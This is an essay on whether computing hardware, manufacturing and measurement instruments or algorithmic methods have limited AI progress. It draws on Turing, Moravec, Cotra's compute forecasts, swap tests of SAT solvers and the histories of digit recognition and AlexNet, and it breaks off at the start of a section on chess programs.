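# Hardware and measurement precision as limits on AI progress

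## What it means for tools to limit AI

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) depends partly on tools: the chips that do the calculating, the factories that make the chips, and the sensors and instruments that supply data. It also depends on methods, which are the programs, network designs and training procedures that people run on those tools. When an AI system does something no earlier system could, the tools or the methods may be the reason. A typical claim is "Image recognition became possible because graphics chips got faster." Whether it is true depends a good deal on what "possible" and "because" mean.

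Computing hardware means processors, memory and the links between them. Manufacturing covers the machines and processes that etch, cut and assemble parts, which determine how fine, fast and cheap a chip or a robot's hand can be. Measuring instruments include the cameras and touch sensors on a robot, as well as the microscopes, telescopes and gene sequencers whose readings researchers feed to AI models. Slow hardware makes a calculation late or expensive, but no later calculation can recover a difference that an instrument was too coarse to detect. "Tool progress" means improvement in any of these tools with the method held fixed. "Algorithmic progress" means better results from the same hardware through better methods.

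Engineers count computation in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on non-integer numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does per second. A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it, or roughly the number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × seconds of training. A thousand chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for ten days (864,000 seconds) perform about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

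For language models, the usual measure of what that computation achieved is pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The loss is the average of −log₂ p over text kept out of training, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If p is 1/4 the loss is 2 bits, and if p is 1/2 it is 1 bit, so lower is better. Pretraining loss doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that gains increasingly come from these later techniques, such as letting a model use more computation while it works out an answer, although more computation in initial training still helps. Better hardware can therefore improve what a system does without changing its pretraining loss.

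### Necessary, affordable, sufficient

"Tool Y made capability X possible" can mean at least three things:

- The tool was physically necessary. Without it nobody could have got the result by that method, however long they waited or however much they spent.
- The tool made the result affordable. People could have had it before, at a price or a delay that nobody would accept.
- The tool was sufficient by itself. Hand it to people who know only the older methods, and the result follows.

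The history of image recognition supports the first claim and refutes the third. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) begins this history in 1960 with Frank Rosenblatt, who built early neural networks (systems that learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units). Rosenblatt saw that the burden on a conventional computer "soon becomes excessive" as the connections multiply. Over the following decades hardware improved by a factor of about 50,000 on one measure, but in 2009 neural networks were still too slow for large-scale use. Researchers then moved them onto graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple operations at once. This made them 5 to 15 times faster at first and more than 35 times faster by 2012, when a network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest after five or six days of training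 on two GPUs.

As a crude estimate, if the factor of 35 carries over to AlexNet, ordinary processors of 2012 would have needed about six months to train it. The GPU alone therefore made the training run practical. Without the factor of 50,000 as well, training would have taken some 26,000 years, which is effectively physically impossible, even ignoring the problem of storing the pictures on a 1960s machine. So the hardware gains as a whole were necessary.

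Faster computers alone were not sufficient. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set out the limits of the shallow networks of the time, which, as Thompson and colleagues recount, could not learn even the rule "one or the other but not both". A computer 50,000 times faster would not have enabled those networks to learn the rule. The solution was to use networks with more layers.

Computing strictly requires particular hardware less often than people tend to assume. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) explained that any digital computer with enough storage and the right program can imitate any other, "considerations of speed apart", so a slow machine can eventually do the work of a fast one. Most claims that a better chip is needed are therefore about money and waiting time, even when the wait would be absurdly long. Claims that a better instrument is needed more often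 mean that the work can't be done without it.

### Machine capacity or programming

Turing asked whether a computer could pass for a person in a typed conversation, and he estimated the hardware it would need. Estimates of the brain's storage ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. He favoured the low end, supposed that most of this storage held visual impressions, and guessed that 10⁹ bits would be enough, at least if the machine only had to match a blind man. The Manchester computer he was using held about 165,000 bits. He thought 10⁷ bits practicable with the techniques of the day, a hundredth of what he guessed was needed, and he expected engineers to close the gap. He was not very worried about speed, because machine parts already ran about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

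Turing wrote that the remaining problem "is mainly one of programming". He estimated that at his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people might finish in fifty years if they threw nothing away. They would write about 1.1 billion digits, just enough to fill the machine's store. He wanted a quicker method, and proposed writing a simple "child" program and then teaching it.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with 10⁹ bits of storage would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of picking out the machine after five minutes. By 2000 an ordinary home computer's disk could store many times that much, but no program could keep up such a conversation convincingly. This fits Turing's view that programming was the hard part, but it would also fit if he had set the hardware requirement far too low.

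McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), who gave artificial intelligence its name, took Turing's side more bluntly in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They granted that existing computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but wrote that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" but people's inability to write programs that took full advantage of the machines they had. One of the four proposers, Nathaniel Rochester, knew the hardware well, having shared responsibility for the design of IBM's 701 computer.

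The proposal also gave a technical reason not to rely on speed alone. A machine that can check whether an answer is right can in principle solve the problem by trying every answer in order, but the proposal rejected this method as inefficient. With n yes-or-no choices there are 2ⁿ candidate answers, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices in the same time.

Sixty-four years later, the computer scientist Rich Sutton reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, building in human knowledge helped for a while, but simpler methods that used far more computation then overtook it. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, for example, relied on massive search and special hardware, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode how humans understand the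 game. Sutton traces the pattern to the falling cost of computation, which makes far more computing available over a period slightly longer than a research project, even though the amount looks constant during the project.

In Sutton's account, computing power needs methods that can use it, such as search and learning. He describes success as arriving when computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". He is giving advice about which methods to back, assuming that hardware keeps getting cheaper. He does not measure how much of any gain came from the chips, and four cases that he chose himself cannot show how often the opposite happened.

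Thompson and colleagues use a small simulation to demonstrate a fairly clear mechanism behind the pattern. They generated data in which 10 out of 1,000 possible factors mattered. A model with exactly the right 10 factors built in reached a given accuracy with 15 observations. A model that had to consider all 1,000 needed 1,500 observations, or 175 with regularisation, which here pushes most of the factors' weights to zero. An "expert" model with nine factors right and one wrong did well on small amounts of data but then stopped improving, and the flexible, regularised model passed it once data were plentiful. Human knowledge substitutes for data and computation while those are scarce, but its mistakes later limit accuracy. The simulation also gives some support to the other side, because regularisation cut the need for data more than eightfold with no change of computer, although it saved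 much less computation than data.

McCarthy and colleagues in 1955 and Sutton in 2019 disagree partly because they consider different timescales. McCarthy and colleagues asked what limited progress on the machines they had, while Sutton asks which methods work best over decades in which machines improve by large factors. Both could be right, and Turing partly agrees with each, since his answer to the programming problem was a machine that learns. Their real disagreement is over how much more a better method could have got out of an old computer, which people can test.

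### The same quarrel in the history of science

Historians of science make much the same argument about telescopes and microscopes. In a 1983 lecture, Derek de Solla Price, a physicist turned historian, discussed the unsung craftsmen "with brains in their fingertips" who often brought about major breakthroughs, according to a summary by the Society for the History of Technology. Rickard's *Tool-driven Scientific Revolutions* reproduces a talk in which the physicist Freeman Dyson counted seven revolutions over five hundred years that began with concepts, from Copernicus to quantum mechanics, and about twenty that began with tools. Dyson said that new concepts explain old things in new ways, while new tools lead to the discovery of new things that need explaining. He was arguing against Thomas Kuhn, whose *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) he thought had persuaded a generation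 that all revolutions come from concepts.

Dyson named only two of his twenty, Galileo's telescope and the X-ray diffraction behind the structure of DNA, and declined to give a full list, so the ratio is more an impression than a measurement. It probably also varies by subject. The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar, in Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology*, suggests that tools dominate where systems are too complicated for theory to get far. When he wrote, crystallising a simple compound by trial and error was still far easier than predicting its crystal structure.

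More recent work has larger samples but a different problem, because some of it counts instruments and methods together. *Predictable serendipity* covers over 750 major discoveries and traces the supposedly lucky ones to the first use of a powerful new tool, such as the improved microscope that revealed cells. *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* extends the case to whole disciplines, but its examples of tools include both randomised controlled trials and particle detectors. A randomised trial is a way of arranging a comparison, and someone could run one with a coin and a notebook. A count that combines the two reveals little about whether instruments or ideas opened up a field. *Redefining the scientific method* also combines them. It finds that every major discovery required sophisticated methods and instruments, but not that these were sufficient.

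The electric battery is an example of a tool that was needed for new theories but was not enough to produce them. *Building on What We Have Learned* follows two lines of work that began with the battery, one through chemistry to theories of how atoms combine, the other through physics to Faraday and Maxwell's electromagnetism. Neither line could have started as it did without the battery, but people using the same device arrived at quite different theories, and needed decades of further thought to develop them.

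### Changing one thing at a time

A working rule for identifying tool progress is to hold the method fixed, change the tool, and see what improves. The reverse experiment isolates algorithmic progress, and both are called swap tests. We can't rerun seventeenth-century astronomy without Galileo's telescope, but swap tests are often easy to run in computing because old programs and descriptions of old machines survive. The first move to GPUs came close to a clean swap test, since much the same networks ran 5 to 15 times faster on a different chip.

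Much of the evidence people cite for hardware does not meet this standard. Thompson and colleagues gathered 1,058 research papers and found that, on ImageNet, systems with half the error used roughly 512 (2⁹) times as much computation. Differences in computation accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in performance. This association is strong, but the systems differed in design as well as size, so the figures cannot show what more computation would have done for any one design.

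In some cases the rule is hard to apply even in principle, because researchers can't change the tool without also changing the method. One example is the number format, which is the way a chip stores a number, including how many bits it uses for range and how many for precision. Chips that use fewer bits per number do more operations per second, but training may break down unless researchers also change the training method.

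The effects of software are similarly hard to separate from those of hardware. A program tuned for one chip may run badly on another, and a method can succeed mainly because it suits the available chips, which the computer scientist Sara Hooker has called the hardware lottery. Even the GPU speed-up depended on rewriting the code.

Training data also affects AI progress, separately from chips and training procedures. Cleaner text improves a model trained on the same hardware with the same procedure, and many estimates count that gain as algorithmic progress. But if the better data came from a sharper microscope, the gain is due to a better tool.

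The first test uses only arithmetic to check whether the hardware of a given date had the capacity for a task. The roboticist Hans Moravec's estimates of the brain's computing power are the best-known attempt. The swap test comes next, for cases where someone can still run the old method or the old machine. Where the record consists of hundreds of different systems, researchers have to estimate statistically how much of the progress came from computing and how much from algorithms, which is difficult because some gains appear only when both change together. The discussion then turns to precision, first in the numbers inside a chip and then in the machines that make it. Export controls on chips offer a rough natural experiment, since they restrict hardware while published methods stay open to everyone. Robots allow a more direct check, the teleoperation test, in which a person takes over the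 controls to see whether the body and sensors are good enough for the job. Models trained on scientific data are limited by the noise ceiling, the best score that any model could reach given the errors in the measurements.

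## Estimating whether the hardware of a given date was enough

The first test compares the computation a capability needs with what machines of a given date could supply. If the need was far above the supply, hardware ruled out that route to the capability, whatever else people knew. If the supply passed the need years before the capability appeared, something other than raw computing power was missing. Supply is easier to establish, because manufacturers and benchmark lists record it. People have estimated the need either by extrapolating from the brain or by counting the operations of an existing AI system.

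### Scaling up from the eye

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) first estimated the computing power needed to match human vision. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated each image as a million points. He judged the visual cortex to be a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that carries out one simple operation, such as picking out edges, and he took the eye to handle ten images a second, which gives 10,000 whole-image operations a second. A PDP-10, the computer that AI laboratories mostly used in the 1970s, took 160 seconds to do one, so it was too slow by a factor of 1.6 million. Moravec reduced this factor to about 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture. He also estimated the power of the whole brain from the number of distinct states that 40 billion neurons could reach each second,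 and found it equal to about a million PDP-10s.

Moravec estimated that $1,000 would already buy a machine only somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, and he expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five. At that rate, a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a human brain by 1986. But by his later account, $1,000 in 1990 bought a low-end personal computer about as fast as a PDP-10, so a million dollars bought the equivalent of roughly a thousand PDP-10s, not the million his forecast implied.

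Moravec thought researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only the machines to run them. He didn't expect computing power to write the programs, but he thought more of it would let researchers try out rival schemes instead of arguing about them. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), almost certainly written by John McCarthy, whose initials are on the file, flatly denies that brute-force solutions were known. McCarthy saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the power, and he thought the computers of 1976 could do it if people programmed them well enough. He granted that the shortest path might include Moravec's million-fold increase.

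Two decades later, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) based his estimate instead on the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it fairly well and roboticists had written programs that do much the same job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

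The last step is the shaky one. Moravec scaled by volume, but scaling by his own neuron counts, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, would give 10¹², a hundred times less. In an earlier estimate, which he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he did scale by neuron count and got 10¹³. He offered Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat Kasparov, as a check. It ran at about a thirtieth of his figure for a brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could use a thirtieth of his brain for chess. Nobody has measured that fraction, so I wouldn't put much weight on the agreement.

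Moravec also argued from history. The power available to an individual AI program stayed near 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, because funding shrank and laboratories bought cheaper machines, while computers in general improved a hundred thousandfold. After 1990 that power doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read print and take dictation. This timing is consistent with a hardware limit. But Moravec also describes programmers in the same years switching from writing feature detectors by hand to letting programs learn from examples, so the timing cannot separate the effect of faster hardware from the effect of the new method.

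Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. He gave most weight to estimating the computation needed to imitate the brain's parts. Roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross the brain's synapses (the junctions between neurons) each second, and if imitating each one takes between 1 and 100 FLOP, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He gave less weight to scaling up from the retina, because the rest of the brain may work differently. For an upper bound, he used the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10 per cent.

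### From running a mind to training one

Those figures concern running a finished system, and training one takes far more. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to estimate the training cost of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would lift world economic growth from about 3 per cent a year to something like 30. Her main formula was:

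training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the computation the model does per second of its own experience. H, the "effective horizon", is roughly how many seconds of experience pass before the model gets a useful signal about how well it did. The bracketed term is the number of such stretches needed to train the model, which grows with P, its number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets). Cotra set P near 3 × 10¹⁴, α near 0.8 and F near 10¹⁶, which is ten times her central figure for the brain.

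She was least sure of H, which she thought could plausibly be anything from one second to several years. A year contains about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the choice of H can change the answer by a factor of more than ten million. Her median estimates therefore ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP.

Other anchors are even further apart. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 10²⁴ FLOP in the first 32 years of life (10⁹ seconds). For evolution, Cotra multiplied the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons by 10²⁵ FLOP/s and got 10⁴¹ FLOP. That rate is about what 10²¹ nematode worms would perform at 10,000 FLOP/s each. She gave 65 per cent of the weight to the three neural-network versions combined, 5 per cent to the lifetime anchor, 10 per cent to the evolution anchor and 10 per cent to a version based on the size of the human genome. The last 10 per cent was for the possibility that even evolution's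 total would not be enough.

Cotra then ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP, about the largest training run of 2019, and lowered the probability of everything up to 10²⁷. She reasoned that companies would already have paid for such a run if it led to transformative AI. Combining this with forecasts of chip prices, spending and algorithmic progress gave a median date of about 2050. According to the post *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, the median moved to 2040 under her aggressive assumptions and to 2090 under her conservative ones.

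### The forecasts in late 2026

Moravec's 1998 hardware forecast has held up well on speed. He expected home computers to reach 10¹⁴ instructions per second before 2030, and Nvidia's RTX 5090, a $2,000 graphics card released in 2025, performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. But he also thought matching the brain would take 100 million megabytes of memory, and the card has 32,000, about 1/3,000 as much.

He also said little about training in his forecast. Kaplan (2026) published the pretraining loss curve of the AI company Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic disclosed at the same time that its frontier models had mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including training after pretraining. One commenter replied that the strongest may have used more. The home graphics card would need about 32,000 years to perform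 10²⁶ FLOP. Moravec did expect manufacturers to train robots on larger machines, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those inside the robots, but a thousand of these cards would still need 32 years.

Cotra's headline date cannot be tested yet, because the world economy is growing far more slowly than 30 per cent a year. *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) reports that she brought her median forward to 2040 in August 2022. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) traces most of the error to one input. Cotra was fairly close on spending and chip prices, but she assumed that algorithms would become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, when the gain was closer to threefold. Effective compute, which is computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods using it, therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had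 assumed. Over six years that compounds to a gap of nearly 700 times. A later version of the model gives a date of 2030 when it uses the measured rates.

Cotra stated her anchors for the methods of 2020, so a comparison with current models should account for later improvements. If efficiency triples each year, it rises by a factor of 729 in six years, which makes 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is still some 140 times below her lowest neural-network median. Yet models trained with about 10²⁶ FLOP often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Cotra's anchors may have been too high for much valuable work, but her threshold was a change in the whole economy, and nobody yet knows what that takes.

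The model's output also depends heavily on who supplies its inputs. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, forecasters with strong track records supplied some of the inputs, and the model returned about a 35 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked for the probability directly, the same forecasters gave a median answer of 3.75 per cent.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3 on old supercomputers

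We can also estimate the computation needed without relying on the brain, by counting an existing system's operations. GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) are language models from OpenAI. Training a model of this kind takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to calculate the corrections to the parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so it took 6 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹ ≈ 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which matches OpenAI's published figure. OpenAI didn't publish a figure for GPT-2, but outside estimates are near 2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

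The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by their measured speed at solving a huge set of equations. Dividing the computation required for training by this speed gives the training time. Real training rarely keeps a machine as busy as that benchmark does, so the table also gives the time at a third of the measured speed. That fraction is an assumption and may be too high for machines with slow internal networks.

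| Fastest machine, November list | Measured FLOP/s | GPT-2, full speed | GPT-2, one-third speed | GPT-3, full speed | GPT-3, one-third speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI White, 2000 | 4.9 × 10¹² | 13 years | 39 years | 2,000 years | 6,000 years |
| BlueGene/L, 2005 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 82 days | 250 days | 35 years | 106 years |
| Tianhe-1A, 2010 | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ | 9 days | 27 days | 3.9 years | 12 years |

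Memory is less of an obstacle than speed. Training usually stores about 16 bytes per parameter (its value, its gradient and two running averages), or 24 gigabytes for GPT-2 and 2.8 terabytes for GPT-3, plus working space. ASCI White had about 6 terabytes. BlueGene/L had more in total but only half a gigabyte in each of its 65,536 nodes, so GPT-3 would have had to be split across at least 5,500 nodes, with heavy data traffic between them.

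Each of these machines cost very roughly $100 million. Spread over a five-year life, that is about $55,000 a day before electricity and staff. At that rate, training GPT-2 would have cost about $14 million in 2005 and $1.5 million in 2010. The 2010 figure is within reach of a large research project, though not of an ordinary university group. To train GPT-3 within one year, a government would have needed 12 Tianhe-1As in 2010 (about $1.2 billion), 106 BlueGene/Ls in 2005 ($11 billion) or 6,000 ASCI Whites in 2000. The ASCI Whites would have contained nearly fifty million processors and cost $600 billion, around 6 per cent of American national income that year.

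With an unlimited budget, GPT-2 was feasible in 2000 and GPT-3 by 2005 at the latest. On a research group's budget, GPT-2 was borderline in 2010 and GPT-3 was infeasible. In 2000 it would have made sense to wait, because a GPT-2 training run started then on ASCI White would have finished in 2039, long after one started on a BlueGene/L bought five years later.

On the arithmetic alone, ASCI White, the fastest computer of 2000, would have needed 6,000 years to train GPT-3 but could have run the trained model at about the pace of speech. Running GPT-3 takes about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so ASCI White could have produced four or five tokens a second at a third of its speed.

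### Hardware that waits for a method

A compute overhang is the surplus that results when enough hardware exists before anyone has a method that makes good use of it. The talk *Early retirement how soon* used the word in this sense when it asked whether someone might discover AI's "secret sauce" in a world where the processing power to run a human mind was already cheap. An overhang can make progress abrupt, because the first people with the method can use all the existing machines without waiting for new factories.

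GPT-2 is a modest example of a hardware overhang. A machine that could train it in a month existed nine years before OpenAI released the model. The overhang was partly nominal, though, because governments had built such machines for other work. Moravec made the same point in 1998 about supercomputers costing tens of millions of dollars, which their owners needed for physical simulations and were unlikely to give up to imitate one human. The training text was missing too. OpenAI collected it from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and Reddit opened only in 2005.

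Better methods can also turn old hardware into an overhang by lowering the amount of computation required. backslashN had this worry about the figure of 10²⁶ FLOP. Some proposals for international agreements on AI rely on monitoring the largest computing clusters, and they would be much less effective if smaller, unmonitored clusters were already enough to train a dangerous model.

### Signs that an estimate has gone wrong

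Counting GPT-3's operations shows how much computation is enough for one method, but not the least that any method would need. Although the hardware of 2000 ruled out training GPT-3 in a reasonable time, it didn't rule out every program that could write as well. In his brain estimates, Carlsmith likewise notes that showing an amount is enough is easier than showing it is required. An estimate that treats a sufficient amount as the minimum proves wrong when somebody gets the same result with much less computation, as happened to Cotra's inputs within a few years.

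McCarthy's comments of 1976 give a test for the opposite mistake, blaming the machine when the method is missing. If brute force really solved vision, McCarthy argued, someone could demonstrate it slowly on a single picture. If no one can, more than speed is missing. By Moravec's figures, full processing of one picture took a thousand operations of 160 seconds each, or 160,000 seconds. That is under two days on a PDP-10, and Moravec had already used several times as much computer time. A newer model would need about nine hours.

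Moravec's best reply would be that people find methods by trying things. At two days a picture, a researcher gets through about 180 pictures a year, while the vision programs that eventually worked learned from more than a million. The calculation for GPT-2 also leaves out trial and error. It covers one successful run by people who already know what to do, but in 2005 each attempt would have taken eight months on the world's fastest computer, and ten attempts nearly seven years. Where the need for trial runs matters, the capability arrives years after the hardware can handle a single run, once repeated attempts are practical too. The same delay would appear if nobody had thought of the method, so to distinguish the two explanations, a historian needs records of what people tried and how much computing they used.

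Disagreement between methods that ought to agree is a warning sign in brain estimates. Moravec's, for example, differed a hundredfold between scaling by volume and scaling by neurons. The faster computing grows, the less such a difference changes the estimated date. Carlsmith's plausible range covers a factor of 10,000, which takes twenty years to cross at the tenfold improvement every five years that Moravec described in 1976, but about four at the 10.7-fold yearly growth in effective compute that Alexander reports. This is why Alexander found that dropping all but the most plausible of Cotra's anchors barely changed her model's dates, while correcting the growth rate moved them by decades.

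## Running old methods on new machines and new methods on old ones

A swap test shows how far a new method would have got on an old machine, or an old method on a new one. The complete test takes four runs, trying both methods on both machines. Few people have done all four, because doing so requires a working old computer and old programs that still run.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, managed it for SAT solvers, programs that work out whether any combination of yes-or-no choices can satisfy a long list of conditions. They took three solvers written between 1996 and 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, and ran them all on a Pentium III computer from 1999 and a server from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. On average they solved these percentages:

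| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers of 1996–2003 | 26.3 | 40.0 |
| Solvers of 2016–2019 | 46.8 | 95.5 |

The new computer alone added 13.7 percentage points, and the new solvers alone added 20.5. If the two gains were additive, the new solvers on the new computer would have solved 60.5 per cent. They solved 95.5 per cent. The extra 35 points are the interaction, the part of the gain that appears only when both the computer and the solvers change.

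The main effect of a change is its average effect across both settings of the other factor. The new computer adds 13.7 points with old solvers and 48.7 with new ones, so its main effect is 31.2 points. The main effect of the new solvers is 38.0. These sum to the total gain of 69.2, but only because averaging splits the interaction equally between them. Counting the new solvers first and the new computer second gives hardware 70 per cent of the gain, while the reverse order gives it 20 per cent. Both calculations are correct, so a single percentage for "the share due to hardware" means little without an explanation of how the interaction was handled.

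The size of the interaction also depends on the scale used to measure gains. If a new computer is ten times as fast and a new method needs a tenth of the steps, together they are 100 times as fast. There is then no interaction if gains are expected to multiply, but a large one if they are expected to add. Researchers who time programs therefore usually report gains as factors. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, studied programs that find the best plan under a set of constraints. Computers became about 20 times faster over the period. Algorithms became about 9 times faster for problems where quantities could take any value and about 50 times faster for those where some had to be whole numbers. The combined gains were 180-fold and 1,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounted for 58 per cent of the smaller gain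 and 43 per cent of the larger.

### Reading digits in 1989 and 2022

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from American postcodes. It had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels, going through them 23 times. Training took three days on a Sun workstation. The trained network misread 5.0 per cent of 2,007 test digits.

The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the program in 2022 and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds, nearly 3,000 times faster than the original. His version misread 4.1 per cent of the digits. The small difference from the original's error rate probably comes from the reconstruction, since the original images seem to be lost and he had to shrink digits from a later collection. A faster machine reduces errors only if someone uses the speed for a larger network, more data or more attempts.

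Karpathy next kept the images and the size of the network fixed, and added later methods one after another:

| Method added | Passes through the images | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| None (the rebuilt 1989 program) | 23 | 4.09% |
| A modern way of scoring wrong answers | 23 | 4.38% |
| AdamW, which sets a separate step size for each parameter | 23 | 3.59% |
| Random shifts of each image by up to one pixel | 60 | 2.19% |
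| Dropout, with a simpler rule for each unit's output (ReLU) | 80 | 1.59% |

Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one. Together the changes cut the mistakes from 82 to 32. They also made training take about four times as long, so by Karpathy's estimate the 1989 workstation would have needed almost 12 days, which was feasible. Nobody has run the new version on a Sun, but given that estimate, a team in 1989 could almost certainly have made 60 per cent fewer errors on its own computer if it had known these methods.

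Finding out what to do would have taken longer. Even if every guess had been right, the four steps in the table would have taken nearly four weeks on the workstation, compared with about 13 minutes on the laptop.

Karpathy also trained both versions on 50,000 images instead of 7,291. The 1989 methods then misread 2.74 per cent and the modern methods 1.25 per cent. The extra data removed 28 mistakes from the old program but only 8 from the improved one, because the later methods and the extra images both work largely by keeping the network from memorising its training examples. This interaction is negative, unlike the one for SAT solvers.

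Hardware also limited the use of more data. Karpathy trained the old program on the larger set for 100 passes, about 30 times as many example presentations as in 1989, which would have taken three months on the Sun. He expected any large further gain to require a bigger network, and so a bigger computer.

### AlexNet

In 2012, AlexNet won the ImageNet contest with the same general type of network as LeCun's 1989 digit reader. According to Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), most of its ingredients were much older. Researchers invented backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how much each connection contributed to an error, in 1963 and reinvented it twice. LeCun then combined it with convolutional layers, which look for the same small pattern everywhere in an image. Hooker argues that ordinary processors could not train networks with many layers because they had too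 little memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch numbers.

In 2009 Rajat Raina and colleagues moved two learning methods onto graphics chips, and the speed-up depended on the method. Dean (2022), in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, reports that deep belief networks, an early kind of many-layered network, ran at up to 72.6 times the speed of the best version for an ordinary processor. This cut one training run from several weeks to about a day. For the other method, sparse coding, the speed-up was 5 to 15 times, which is the figure Thompson and colleagues quote.

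In 2010, Dan Cireşan and colleagues came close to testing an old method on new hardware. They trained plain networks of the 1980s kind, without convolution, by ordinary backpropagation, a learning rule over twenty years old. They made the networks much larger, ran them on a graphics card, and continually fed them newly distorted copies of the training digits, which was a fairly recent technique. The largest network misread 0.35 per cent of the test digits in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, the lowest error rate reported until then.

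*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017) describes AlexNet, a network with 60 million parameters trained on 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. Each image took about 720 million multiplications, compared with 64,000 for a digit in 1989, and training processed about 640 times as many images. LeCun's workstation would have needed about 60,000 years to train it. Dean remembers that people badly underestimated this gap. As a student in 1990, he hoped that using 64 processors instead of one would let neural networks solve interesting problems. He later estimated that they had needed about a million times the computing power of the day.

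Karpathy, in *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, concludes that computing infrastructure and software have limited progress for decades. He thinks LeCun in 1989 would have found AlexNet's design and training algorithm extremely familiar. He gives most of the credit to the thousands of engineers who made chips faster and hard drives bigger, and says AlexNet's three creators did the "final assembly".

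AlexNet also used newer methods. One was the ReLU activation function, which in a test on small images reached a given training error about six times as fast as an older function. If the same factor applied to AlexNet, its five or six days of training would have taken a month or more with the older function. AlexNet also used dropout, which was then new and without which the network badly overfitted, and custom code that split the work between two graphics chips. On the 2010 contest images, the right answer was missing from its top five guesses 17.0 per cent of the time, compared with 25.7 per cent for the best earlier method, which used hand-designed features. Anyone could buy the same graphics cards, so the chips alone can't explain why AlexNet won.

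ImageNet was also new. Its creators released the first version in 2009, after finding pictures through web searches and paying online workers to check the labels. Karpathy counts this as infrastructure too, along with CUDA, the software that made graphics chips easy to program for work other than graphics, so his argument covers more than hardware. He is probably right that no one could have built AlexNet in 1989, whatever they knew. By 2012 the hardware was good enough and cheap enough, and success depended on labelled data and on knowing how to train a large network without it memorising the examples.

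### Deep Blue and the programs that followed

Chess gives a longer record because its players are rated on a common scale, Elo. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of 0.76.

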